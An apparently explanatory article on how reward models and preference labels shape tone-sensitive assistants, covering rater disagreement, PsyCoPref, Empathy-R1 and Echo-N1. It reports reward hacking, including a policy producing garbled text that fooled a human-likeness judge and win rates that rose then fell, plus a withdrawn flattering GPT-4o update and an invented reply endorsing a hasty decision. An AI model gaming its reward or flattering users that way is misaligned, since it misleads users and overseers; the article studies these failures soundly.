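# Reward model design and bias in preference optimisation for tone-sensitive assistants

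## What a reward model does for an assistant whose tone matters

A reward model is a program that scores an AI assistant's replies. Developers use these scores during training as a stand-in for human judgement, because people could not grade every reply the assistant's language model produces. Training adjusts that model, called the policy, step by step so that its replies earn higher scores. If the scores favour a trait the designers did not intend, training pushes the policy towards that trait too.

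An assistant is tone-sensitive when a reply with the right content can still fail the user because of the attitude it conveys. Examples include assistants for counselling support, companionship, tutoring and customer care. These domains are narrow, meaning that each serves one kind of need and has its own conventions about how to speak. Conventions that suit one domain often don't suit another. For example, the instructions in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) forbid formal customer-service phrasing such as "I apologize for the inconvenience", which would be polite in a chat about a late parcel.

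*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than one in eight American adolescents and young adults, and nearly a quarter of American adults, use language models for mental health support.

Tutoring shows why a narrow domain may need its own score. A tutor must give enough help to keep the student from getting stuck while leaving them something to work out. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, argue that ordinary preference training favours helping because it rewards replies that are immediately useful and penalises questions whose value appears only several turns later. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) likewise links giving solutions away too early to training for general helpfulness. *PERSA* (2026) addresses an even narrower domain, training a model to give feedback in a professor's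 style.

### Tone, style and safety

Tone is the attitude a reply conveys to the user. Style is the reply's length, wording and layout. Safety is the absence of harmful content and harmful omissions, such as a missing warning.

Writers on training often do not separate tone from style. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (print edition 2026), illustrates style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and gives the user permission to rest. The example shows a difference in tone, but the warm reply is also twice as long and gives more specific advice. Someone who prefers it may be responding to the warmth, the length or the advice, and their vote alone does not show which.

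Tone and safety can vary independently. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes asking versions of one model, each trained to have a different personality, where to buy steroids. Every version refused in its own manner. He also retells an experiment in which a simulated user in distress asked a companion-like model whether it could be just the two of them forever. Two replies were affectionate, but only one was safe. In the unsafe reply, the model promised to be the user's only connection. In the safe one, it said it was glad to be a confidant, then warned that cutting oneself off from people is unhealthy.

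The following example is invented and will come up again. A student tells a support assistant that they have failed an exam and are going to quit their course. The assistant could send any of three replies.

| Reply | Text | Tone | Style | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm so sorry. That's a horrible feeling after all that work. You know yourself best, and if you want to quit, quitting is the right choice." | Warm | Short, plain | Poor: endorses a large decision and omits the alternatives |
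| B | "I'm so sorry. That's a horrible feeling after all that work. I'd wait before quitting, though. You may be able to resit. Shall we check the rules?" | Warm | Short, plain | Good |
| C | "One failed exam does not normally end a course. Check the resit rules and the withdrawal deadline before deciding." | Cold | Short, plain | Good on content |

A grader who looks only at tone ranks A and B equally and C last. The three differ little in style. On safety, A comes last, and C passes because everything in it is true and useful. C's pass is debatable, since a student who feels brushed off may not write again, and some clinicians would call that a harm. A's ranking is also debatable, because the student might be better off leaving, but in A the assistant decides the matter after one message, without the information it needs.

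Chi and colleagues measured a difference much like the one between A and B. They had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, once with no persona, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then rated how much each reply soothed the user, reframed the situation, and endorsed the user's own reading of it. Both personas soothed more than the default did. The friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Across 8,930 replies, the correlation between soothing and endorsing was 0.04, so how comforting a reply was barely predicted whether it agreed with the user. The study shows that the two behaviours are separate, but it covered only first replies and did not follow the users afterwards, so it does not show that endorsement hurts people.

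### Why there is no answer key

In some fields, a program called a verifier can check the answer and take the place of the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics (checked by a symbolic solver), code (unit tests), formal logic (a proof checker), factual questions (a database lookup) and games (the final result). Verifiers have weaknesses too, since a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, but their standard does not depend on taste.

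No verifier can determine whether B is better than A, because many different replies to the student would be good, and the right one depends on the moment. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same user may want reassurance first, then understanding, then practical guidance, so a reply that suits the first turn can be wrong by the fifth. Even for style, a program can count words but can't determine how many this student needed.

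Experts can disagree about the quality of a reply even when safety is at stake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model replies to mental health messages, using a shared rubric, or written list of criteria. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the usual minimum is 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where agreement would matter most. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found stronger agreement on empathy, with a median of 0.53 between experts, but only 0.28 for fluency. Expert judgement of tone is therefore not arbitrary, but experts don't agree closely enough for their ratings to be treated as correct answers.

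This affects the choice of training method. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, written for a service the company is winding down, advises developers to check whether independent experts converge on the same answers and to consider reframing the task if they don't. It also lists style and safety among the objectives the method can serve, which for a support assistant conflicts with the advice about expert agreement.

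Macina and colleagues tried something close to training tutors only on what developers can check. A simulated student attempted a new problem after each lesson, and the tutor's reward rose with the student's improvement, provided that a language model judge found no false statements and no solution given away. After training, the 27-billion-parameter tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although the reward did not specify this behaviour. But it kept the emotional shortcomings of the model it was trained from. The reward measured learning and gave no separate credit for encouragement.

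*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar result for general chat. Training with a verifier on a broad set of web questions gave a score of 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended replies. Using a reward model on such questions gave 47.8, and using one on chat prompts gave 61.2. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as judge, so some of that gain may come from preferences the judge shares with the reward model. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) reports that reward models built on human preferences became the dominant approach for tasks without a verifier, and these scores help explain why.

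### The stages of training

Training starts from a base model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to imitate good replies to example prompts. OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples at this stage, according to the RLHF Book. A support assistant would be trained on replies by experienced counsellors, including B. But imitation gives the model one acceptable reply without showing what makes another reply worse, and training on narrow data can make the model worse. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) cites work in which training on tutoring dialogue degraded a model's factuality and reasoning.

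The next step is to collect preferences. Writing the ideal answer to a distressed student is hard, but most people can choose between two answers. Each choice produces a preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Huang and colleagues collected theirs from emotional-support conversations with real users. They cut each conversation at some point, had several strong language models write the next reply, and showed annotators the replies in anonymous pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. This produced 2,800 pairs, which they used to train a model that writes grading criteria for each turn. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. Less data is often available in a narrow domain, so each doubtful label has more influence on training.

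Developers then fit the reward model. Usually they take the fine-tuned language model, alter it to output a single number, and train it until chosen replies score above rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability that one reply is preferred. The training data records which reply was chosen but not why. In *PERSA* the preferred feedback comes from the professor or has an instructor's approval, so the score reflects both correctness and the professor's manner. That suits *PERSA*'s purpose, but it would suit a counselling service less well if the warmest annotator was also the most agreeable, because the score could then reward agreeableness along with warmth.

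Last, the developers optimise the policy. It writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Alone, this would push the policy towards whatever text scores highest, sensible or not. So the algorithm also subtracts a penalty as the policy drifts from the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The developers set the strength of the penalty, and the lighter it is, the further the assistant can change to get higher scores. Lambert's *Regularization* uses "over-optimization" to mean that a model learns so much from one reward that its performance drops on material unlike its training data.

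That is the textbook order, but leading developers now repeat and mix the stages over many rounds, and they often add training with verifiers for mathematics and code.

### RLHF, DPO and GRPO

The three abbreviations that turn up most often do not name three versions of the same thing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole process of learning a reward from human preferences and using it to train a policy. InstructGPT used this process, with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm for the final step.

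Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so it is simpler to run and takes less compute. When someone has chosen reply B over reply A, DPO adjusts the policy to make B more likely relative to A than it was under the reference model. In its basic form, DPO learns only from replies that have already been collected. If the policy develops a new bad habit during training, the data may contain no examples of it.

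Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one way to carry out the optimisation step. The policy might write eight replies to the student's message. GRPO compares each reply's score with the average of the eight, then reinforces the replies above the average and discourages those below it. It works the same way whether the scores come from a reward model, a verifier or an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to grade replies). Because GRPO uses only relative scores, it will reinforce the best-scoring replies even if all eight tell the student to quit.

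*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* recommends preference optimisation when several replies are plausible but differ in how well they teach, and the student's case is similar. It also warns against treating the scorer as impartial, since choosing a scorer is itself a training decision. That warning raises three questions.

When Chi and colleagues showed the Reddit replies to 94 members of the public, their majority votes identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. The same people rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Such raters could easily label A and B as equally good, and a reward model fitted to their labels would learn to reward warmth but miss the difference in advice.

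Optimisation can amplify small errors in a reward model's scores. A slight bias towards one kind of reply is harmless if the model only grades replies, but training applies that bias thousands of times and can turn it into a habit in the policy. The best-known warning is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

The score depends on whose ratings the reward model learned from. The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed were careful, but they had different priorities. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to culture. An average of their ratings matches none of their views, and the student may want something different from all of them.

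## Where the preference labels come from

Every preference pair records a choice made by crowd workers, professionals in the field, the assistant's own users, or language models that apply written principles. Each would judge a reply to the student who failed an exam with different knowledge and a different stake in the answer. Outsiders can seldom check who made the choices. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that developers publish little about who labels most reward datasets. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most of the major RLHF papers it covered gave no figure for agreement between annotators.

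### Crowd workers

When crowd workers choose between two replies, their labels reflect their own taste and also the developer's, which has already shaped the process through the instructions, the recruitment and the rules for discarding careless work.

The members of the public in the Reddit study by Chi and colleagues were American adults recruited through Prolific. They judged support offered to strangers, and about three of them rated each reply. On the measure that Jafari and colleagues used for their psychiatrists, their agreement was 0.29 for how much a reply soothed the user and 0.08 for endorsement. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three such people's endorsement ratings would raise reliability to only about 0.21. A label that depends on noticing endorsement, as the choice between replies A and B does, would therefore be mostly noise. The two clinically trained annotators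 also found endorsement hard to judge. On a slightly different measure, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement.

Longer instructions may not help. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* cites evidence that crowd workers on short tasks tend not to read complicated guidelines. In its own comparison of 200 conversations, how much the crowd agreed with experts on a criterion was only weakly related to how much the experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.17). The same correlation for a language model was 0.67.

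The make-up of the crowd also matters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups defined by age and ethnicity. All of them judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After removing 19 raters for poor work, the researchers had 104 judgements of each conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the in-house safety experts' on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts found the conversation unsafe and the crowd found it safe, and in 4% the reverse happened.

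Agreement also varied between ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed most by inter-rater reliability, but white raters agreed most by the share who picked the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error. Their raters judged the safety of adversarial conversations, so the percentages don't carry over to the tone of a support service. Still, with this much disagreement, replacing a panel of three raters with three others could easily change the majority answer.

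### Professionals

Professionals' clinical outlooks shape their ratings, but the developer decides which professionals to ask and usually what to ask them. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric together and still differed in predictable directions. They disagreed most about how well a reply made clear the limits of an AI. The strictest psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. The most lenient was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the most lenient psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, the strictest gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. Both standards are defensible, and more careful rating would not reconcile them, so the developer sets the standard by choosing the raters.

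Pooling ratings from a bigger panel can make the average steadier, but it does not make the experts agree more with each other. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports agreement of only 0.20 to 0.26 between individual counselling experts on most scales, for simulated sessions in Japanese. Estimates for the experts' pooled ratings were 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers treat these only as descriptive summaries because different experts rated different simulated clients.

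OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a much larger exercise, in which more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated replies for safety, analysed them or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to conversations about severe mental health symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing would agree 50% of the time.

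OpenAI first writes its own detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and then asks outside experts to review them. The company reports that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, in conversations it chose for their difficulty. It does not explain how it handled the clinicians' disagreements when training the model.

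Professionals and the public sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated answers from Google's Gemini above those of human therapists on all six measures, much as general participants did. But the study had only 23 therapist responses, and broad measures such as clarity could miss a difference in endorsement.

### Users

Users know better than any outside rater what they wanted from a reply and how it made them feel. They supply labels once the assistant is in service, but only if they take the time to give a thumbs-up or a star rating, or to choose between two replies.

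This source seems the most likely to favour reply A, because that reply gives a student who hopes for permission to quit exactly that. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for flattery. A rating collected months later, after the student had resat the exam or left, would be more informative about the advice, but it would be hard to collect and harder to trace to one reply. Chi and colleagues did not ask people in distress to rate replies to their own messages, so it is unclear how much such people's choices would differ from those of the Prolific raters.

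### Language models applying written principles

A language model can grade far more replies than a human panel could. The principles it applies reflect the taste of the people who wrote them. How it interprets those principles depends on its training, including the preferences of whoever labelled its data. The developer's taste also affects the labels, because the developer decides how to weight the principles and which pairs to keep.

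The evidence on how well models do this is mixed. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* reports that language models, when explaining their scores, often gave credit for respectful tone and tidy structure in sessions with little emotional depth. Chi and colleagues had better results with narrow definitions. On endorsement, their two language model judges had agreement of 0.63 and 0.65 with the average of the clinically trained annotators, compared with 0.41 for the average of the lay raters.

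### How PsyCoPref turns principles into pairs

PsyCoPref is a counselling dataset whose labels come from a language model. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built it because researchers can't access most real counselling sessions for privacy reasons. They gathered 26,483 client statements from existing datasets. For each statement, four models drawn at random from a pool of 20 replied as a psychotherapist.

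GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the researchers had written with experts in social work and psychiatry:

- empathy
- relevance to the client's situation
- clarity and conciseness
- avoidance of harmful content
- encouragement of self-exploration
- support for the client's autonomy
- sensitivity to how ready the client is to change

This comes to more than 740,000 scores. Zhang and colleagues paid therapists about $60 an hour for later checks. At that rate, one overall rating for each of the 105,932 replies would have cost about $106,000, assuming a therapist spent one minute per reply.

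A reply's overall score was the plain average of the seven. For training, the researchers kept pairs of replies to the same statement only if the averages differed by at least one point. This left 34,329 pairs, about a quarter of all possible ones.

Averaging the scores limits what a model can learn from the pairs. For two replies' averages to differ by one point, their scores must differ by a total of seven points across the principles. Suppose two replies tie on six principles and differ on harm as much as the scale allows, 5 against 1. Their averages differ by only 4/7, or about 0.57, so the pair is discarded. A harmful reply can therefore be the rejected reply in a pair only if it also scores worse on other principles.

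Replies A and B would probably score about the same, since they are equally warm and clear. GPT-4o might mark A down for harm but up for autonomy, because A tells the student that they know themselves best. None of the seven principles covers whether a reply accepts the client's reading of events too readily.

The dataset is also thin on emergencies. Only 529 of the statements, or 2%, fall under crisis and safety.

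### Whether the labels hold up

Zhang and colleagues hired two psychotherapists through Upwork, a freelancing site, to compare 200 pairs sampled from the dataset. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 pairs. One matched GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170. If neither recorded a tie, both therapists backed GPT-4o's label on 164 pairs and both rejected it on 10. GPT-4o's label therefore matched theirs on 94% of the pairs where they agreed, which is good evidence that the labels are not arbitrary.

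But this check was limited. Only two people did it, and they judged each pair principle by principle before giving an overall preference. This tested whether GPT-4o applied the principles as a therapist would, and gave them less occasion to ask whether these were the right principles. Every pair they saw had also passed the one-point filter, so the check left out close calls.

One suspicious pattern in the labels is that replies from models built by institutions outside English-speaking countries were more likely to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these institutions concentrate on their own languages and put less effort into counselling skills in English. The models' age is another possible cause, since the pool includes two Baichuan 2 models from 2023 alongside much newer ones such as Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o.

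GPT-4o, the scorer, may also give higher marks to phrasing close to its own. The principles favour client-centred counselling, so a more directive manner could lose marks even where clients expect it. Therapists from several countries could help settle this by rating the rejected replies without knowing which model wrote them. Without such ratings, a developer who uses the data can't tell whether the reward model is learning to penalise poor counselling or an unfamiliar manner.

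### What the reward model learned

Zhang and colleagues used the pairs to train two Bradley-Terry reward models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the test, they took 3,291 held-out client statements, paired the best of the four replies with the worst, and again required a gap of one point. On the remaining 2,324 pairs, the smaller model picked GPT-4o's choice 98.1% of the time and the larger one 97.8%. Three leading general reward models scored between 57.9% and 87.3%, and ordinary language models prompted to pick the better reply scored between 78.0% and 88.2%.

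Telling the best reply from the worst is an easy test. In use, the reward model had to rank eight replies from the same policy. These presumably differ much less than replies from different models, and the researchers don't report how accurately it ranked them.

Because the labels come from GPT-4o, a score of 98% measures only agreement with GPT-4o. The therapists matched GPT-4o on 85% and 92% of their own sample. The comparison is rough because that sample was not confined to best-against-worst pairs, but a reward model that predicts GPT-4o's preferences better than therapists do may have learned some that therapists don't share. By the same reasoning, the general reward model at 87.3% may judge counselling no worse than a therapist does. That is harder to say of the one at 57.9%, which did little better than chance.

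Zhang and colleagues have evidence against the charge that their reward model only copies GPT-4o. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset, with and without PsyCoPref. Adding the counselling pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, from 83.6% to 86.1% for the smaller model and from 86.6% to 87.2% for the larger. So the labels carry some information useful beyond GPT-4o's view of counselling.

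With 10,000 training pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 74.5% on RewardBench after training on counselling data alone, compared with 88.8% after general data alone and 89.6% after an even mixture. The mixture also kept 95.8% accuracy on the counselling test, so a developer in a narrow domain has good reason to mix in general preferences.

### What the policy learned

The researchers then trained policies in two ways. One used DPO directly on the PsyCoPref pairs. The other repeated a cycle in which the policy wrote eight replies to each of 6,400 client statements, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. GPT-4o compared the policies' replies with its own, using the same seven principles. The table gives the win rates of the 8-billion-parameter policy.

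| Training | No length limit | Replies about as long as GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on PsyCoPref pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated DPO with the reward model | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Length accounts for part of the success. Under the length limit, the policy trained directly on the pairs only matched GPT-4o. The policy trained with the reward model lost ten points, about as many as the untrained model, but still won more than three-quarters of its comparisons. Training was also steadier with fresh pairs. With the fixed pairs, win rates rose and then fell during training, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward hacking.

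GPT-4o was one of the 20 models in the pool, so it graded some of its own replies, and it later served as both opponent and judge. If it favours its own writing, the win rates understate the trained policy's quality. But the policy learned from GPT-4o's scores on the same principles, so the judge would share any mistaken preference in the labels, and a high win rate could not reveal it.

The therapists' judgements are the best answer to this objection. They compared 200 pairs of replies from the trained policy and GPT-4o, half of them written under the length limit and all shown in shuffled order. They agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 82.5% of cases and clearly preferred the trained policy overall, both with and without the limit. Their main complaint was that its longer replies were less clear when there was no limit. People can therefore see the improvement as well as GPT-4o can, at least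 if they are therapists working from the same principles and judging single replies.

Such a comparison can miss something that both replies leave out. In one published example, a client describes months of fear that relatives or strangers are trying to poison them. The trained policy's reply won because it acknowledged the distress in more detail and explored it further with the client, but neither that reply nor GPT-4o's suggested a medical assessment. Both models were playing a therapist, and Zhang and colleagues intend the replies as drafts for a real therapist to review, which makes the omission less alarming. In an assistant that talks to clients on its own, the same omission could be a serious safety failure.

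### Why experts agree in one study and not in another

PsyCoPref's therapists agreed on 87% of pairs, while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists barely agreed. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. The psychiatrists gave each reply a mark out of five, so a strict rater and a lenient one disagreed even when they would have ranked the replies in the same order. Choosing between two replies removes this effect. The one-point filter had also removed pairs that GPT-4o scored as close in quality. The 87% therefore shows that therapists can tell a much better reply from a much worse one. It is a poor guide to how well they can judge replies of similar quality, which will become more common as a policy improves.

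Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) or tried to explore the other person's experience (0.76), which are both visible in the text. They agreed much less on whether it communicated an understanding of that experience (0.29). A developer can get more consistent labels by asking about visible behaviour, but risks rewarding that behaviour where it isn't wanted.

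Discarding every pair on which experts disagree would also give firmer labels, but it would remove more examples on some topics than on others. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD, so discarding disagreements would tend to remove more of the examples about suicide, where having too few would do the most harm.

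## How a reply is scored

Developers of tone-sensitive assistants have used four designs to score the replies that the policy writes during training: a single number learned from preference pairs, a measure of similarity to another text, a written judgement, and the mood of a simulated user.

### A single number

A scalar reward model, such as the two trained on PsyCoPref, takes the conversation and one reply and outputs one number. In the Bradley-Terry model, if the chosen reply scores *c* and the rejected reply scores *r*, the probability of the annotator's choice is

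P = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − r))

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is −ln P.

Suppose an annotator preferred reply B to reply A for the student who wants to quit, and the model currently scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Had the annotator preferred A, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training would push the scores in the opposite direction, with a gradient a little more than twice as large.

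The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give the same loss as 101.2 and 100.4, so a score of 1.2 does not mean that a reply is good enough to send. The loss also grows quickly as the model scores the rejected reply further above the preferred one. With a gap of 3, the loss is 0.05 if the ranking matches the label and 3.05 if it contradicts it, so one wrong label can add more to the total loss than many correct ones.

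Reply B advises the student to wait, but it also ends with a question, which reply A does not. A model could reduce the loss on this pair equally well by learning to reward closing questions or by learning to reward careful advice. Scalar models typically fail by rewarding this kind of by-product of the labels, most commonly length. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined GRM-LLaMA-3B, a general scalar model trained on 80,000 examples, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Its scores often correlated more with a reply's length than with its content, and human raters found that policies trained with it were wordy.

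### Similarity to another text

A similarity model scores a reply by how close it is to another text. It turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with related meanings get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, used this design for Chinese mental health support, where people often describe their troubles in long posts. Their score compares the reply with the post itself. To train it, they grouped each post with a professional counsellor's reply (the positive) and a worse reply (the negative), and used a triplet loss:

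loss = max(0, cos(post, negative) − cos(post, positive) + m)

The developers choose the margin, *m*. If the margin is 0.2, the positive scores 0.7 and the negative scores 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and training moves the counsellor's reply closer to the post and the other reply further away. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and the example has no further effect. The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, so training with it keeps widening gaps that are already large.

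What such a model learns depends on its negative examples. Yao and colleagues used replies with mismatched emotions, stock sentences that recur throughout the data, and other replies from the same training batch. The model learns to give lower scores to replies that are emotionally mismatched, generic or off-topic. Reply A responds warmly to exactly what the student wrote, so nothing in this training would place it below B. A reply that only paraphrased the student's message might outscore both, since it would be closest to that message in meaning.

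During policy training, a reply earns 1 point if its similarity to the post exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. It earns another point if the output follows a required format, in which the model works through the user's emotions, beliefs and intentions before answering. Because all replies above the threshold earn the same similarity score, the policy has no incentive to push similarity higher, and a reply that barely passes scores the same as an excellent one. Yao and colleagues sampled four replies per post, and if all four pass, the policy learns nothing from this part of the reward.

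Twenty members of the public ranked replies from the finished assistant, Empathy-R1, against those of five other models. They put its replies first 44.3% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the runner-up. The paper's conclusion describes this as "nearly four times" the closest competitor's rate, but the figures in its table give 2.7 times. The result is encouraging for the system as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the score, because the policy had also learned from 200 worked examples reviewed by a psychology professional, and because lay raters easily miss the kind of endorsement in reply A.

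PrefBERT, which Li and colleagues built for long answers, compares the reply with a reference answer instead. It takes both texts as input and predicts how the reply would be rated against the reference, from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 4 became a target of 0.75. For that target, a prediction of 0.65 has a squared error of 0.01. Training reduces the average squared error. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as GRM-LLaMA-3B, and was trained on 19,000 rated answers.

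Li and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter policy with several reward scores and had GPT-4 rate the results out of 5. Before training, the policy scored 3.59. Training with ROUGE-L, which rewards word sequences shared with a reference answer, lowered this to 3.37, and training with BERTScore, which rewards similar embeddings, lowered it to 3.49. PrefBERT, a small model trained on ratings, raised it to 3.98. The much larger GRM-LLaMA-3B raised it to 3.99, although this result was probably inflated by GPT-4's tendency to rate long answers higher.

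None of these prompts concerned emotional support, where a reference answer may be a less reliable guide. If the reference for the student were reply B, a reply that first asked what had happened could lose marks just for differing from it. Someone also has to write a reference for every training prompt.

### Echo-N1 and the written judgement

A generative reward model takes the conversation and the reply, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict that software converts into a number. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, describe such a system for a Chinese companion assistant. They work for NatureSelect, the company that built it, so all the results below are self-reported.

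The team trained two judges of its own, one for empathy and one for sounding human, and added their rewards together. It decided against a scalar model because that would compress a complicated preference into one number and make no use of a language model's ability to reason. Another company's LLM judge could reason, but its verdicts would depend on the wording of the prompt and might change whenever the provider updated the model.

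**Whose preference to learn.** Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that annotators asked to judge empathy drift towards what they would like to hear themselves. A reply that feels natural to a more expressive user may feel intrusive to an avoidant one, and an annotator can't fully adopt either user's perspective. Users' own descriptions of their needs are also unreliable. Someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical ones in a bad week. The team therefore used a language model to infer from the recent conversation what each user wanted.

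The data came from conversations written by human annotators, some of whom had chatted in pairs over four or five days. A language model picked out the moments that called for empathy. Then came a procedure that the team calls critique and rewrite:

1. In the critique step, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the user and their situation, listed what they would welcome and what would offend them, and drew up guidelines for a good reply. It then wrote five replies, graded from 1 to 5, with a reason for each grade.
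2. The person who had originally annotated the conversation checked the results.
3. In the rewrite step, the model revised the weaker replies until it had a "golden" version. The team confined this to replies graded 3 or lower, because revising better ones often made them worse.
4. Each golden reply became the chosen half of a preference pair, with a lower-graded reply as the rejected half.

The annotator's taste still influences the score under this procedure, but Gemini's comes first. Gemini inferred the preference, wrote the candidates and graded them, all under principles the company had set. The annotator's check is a real safeguard, and recognising a good reply is easier than describing one's needs in the abstract. But people tend to approve a plausible analysis when they are shown one, and the paper gives no figure for how often the annotators overruled Gemini's.

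### Judging whether a reply sounds human

The human-likeness judge performs a kind of Turing test, classifying each reply as written by a person or a machine. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the judge labels the reply "human" and 0 otherwise.

At first the team prompted general models to judge replies. When it used such a judge as the reward, the reward kept rising while the policy's replies grew stranger. One published passage starts by dismissing secular morality, then calls the listener a hero and a light, and ends by repeating "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human-written with 95% confidence, and its written analysis treated the broken syntax as evidence of overflowing emotion. The analysis was fluent and specific, but the label was wrong, so a persuasive explanation does not guarantee a correct verdict.

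The team collected outputs like this as hard negatives and trained two judges of its own. One takes only the reply as input, and the other also takes the preceding conversation. In some of the second judge's training dialogues, the team replaced the last user message with one from another dialogue, so that the judge had to check whether the reply made sense in context.

| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hard negatives |
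|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge that sees only the reply failed badly in training, although it looks clearly better on these figures. The policy learned to write natural-sounding lines that ignored the logic of the conversation, and the judge could not detect this. The team therefore used the judge with context, which it calls the only workable choice, even though that judge misses more than two-thirds of the hard negatives. The published hard negative is a free-standing passage, which may put a judge trained on dialogues at a disadvantage. Even so, the chosen judge is known to miss many outputs of the kind that the reply-only judge failed to catch.

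The three general models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test also measured only how well models tell human text from machine text. Telling good replies from bad ones is a different skill, and general models did much better at it.

### Judging empathy

The empathy judge compares the policy's reply with a reference reply to the same message. It writes a short profile of the user and their preferences, analyses and scores both replies, and picks the better one. The policy earns a reward of 1 only if the judge picks its reply. The references were Gemini replies graded 3 out of 5, so the policy had to beat an average reply.

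In a published example, a user preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam says that all the memorising is breaking them. One reply sympathises and asks whether they are still memorising now. The other calls the work torture and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge gives the first reply a 3 and the second a 5, on the grounds that the user wants the misery of memorising acknowledged and the first reply's question turns their attention back to the task.

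That is a sensible reading, but the same instructions could produce a bad judgement for the student who wants to quit. The judge is told to value acceptance and to avoid steering the user towards a particular objective, but not how to treat bad advice about a large decision. A judge that followed the instructions faithfully could prefer reply A, and its written analysis would make the preference sound considerate.

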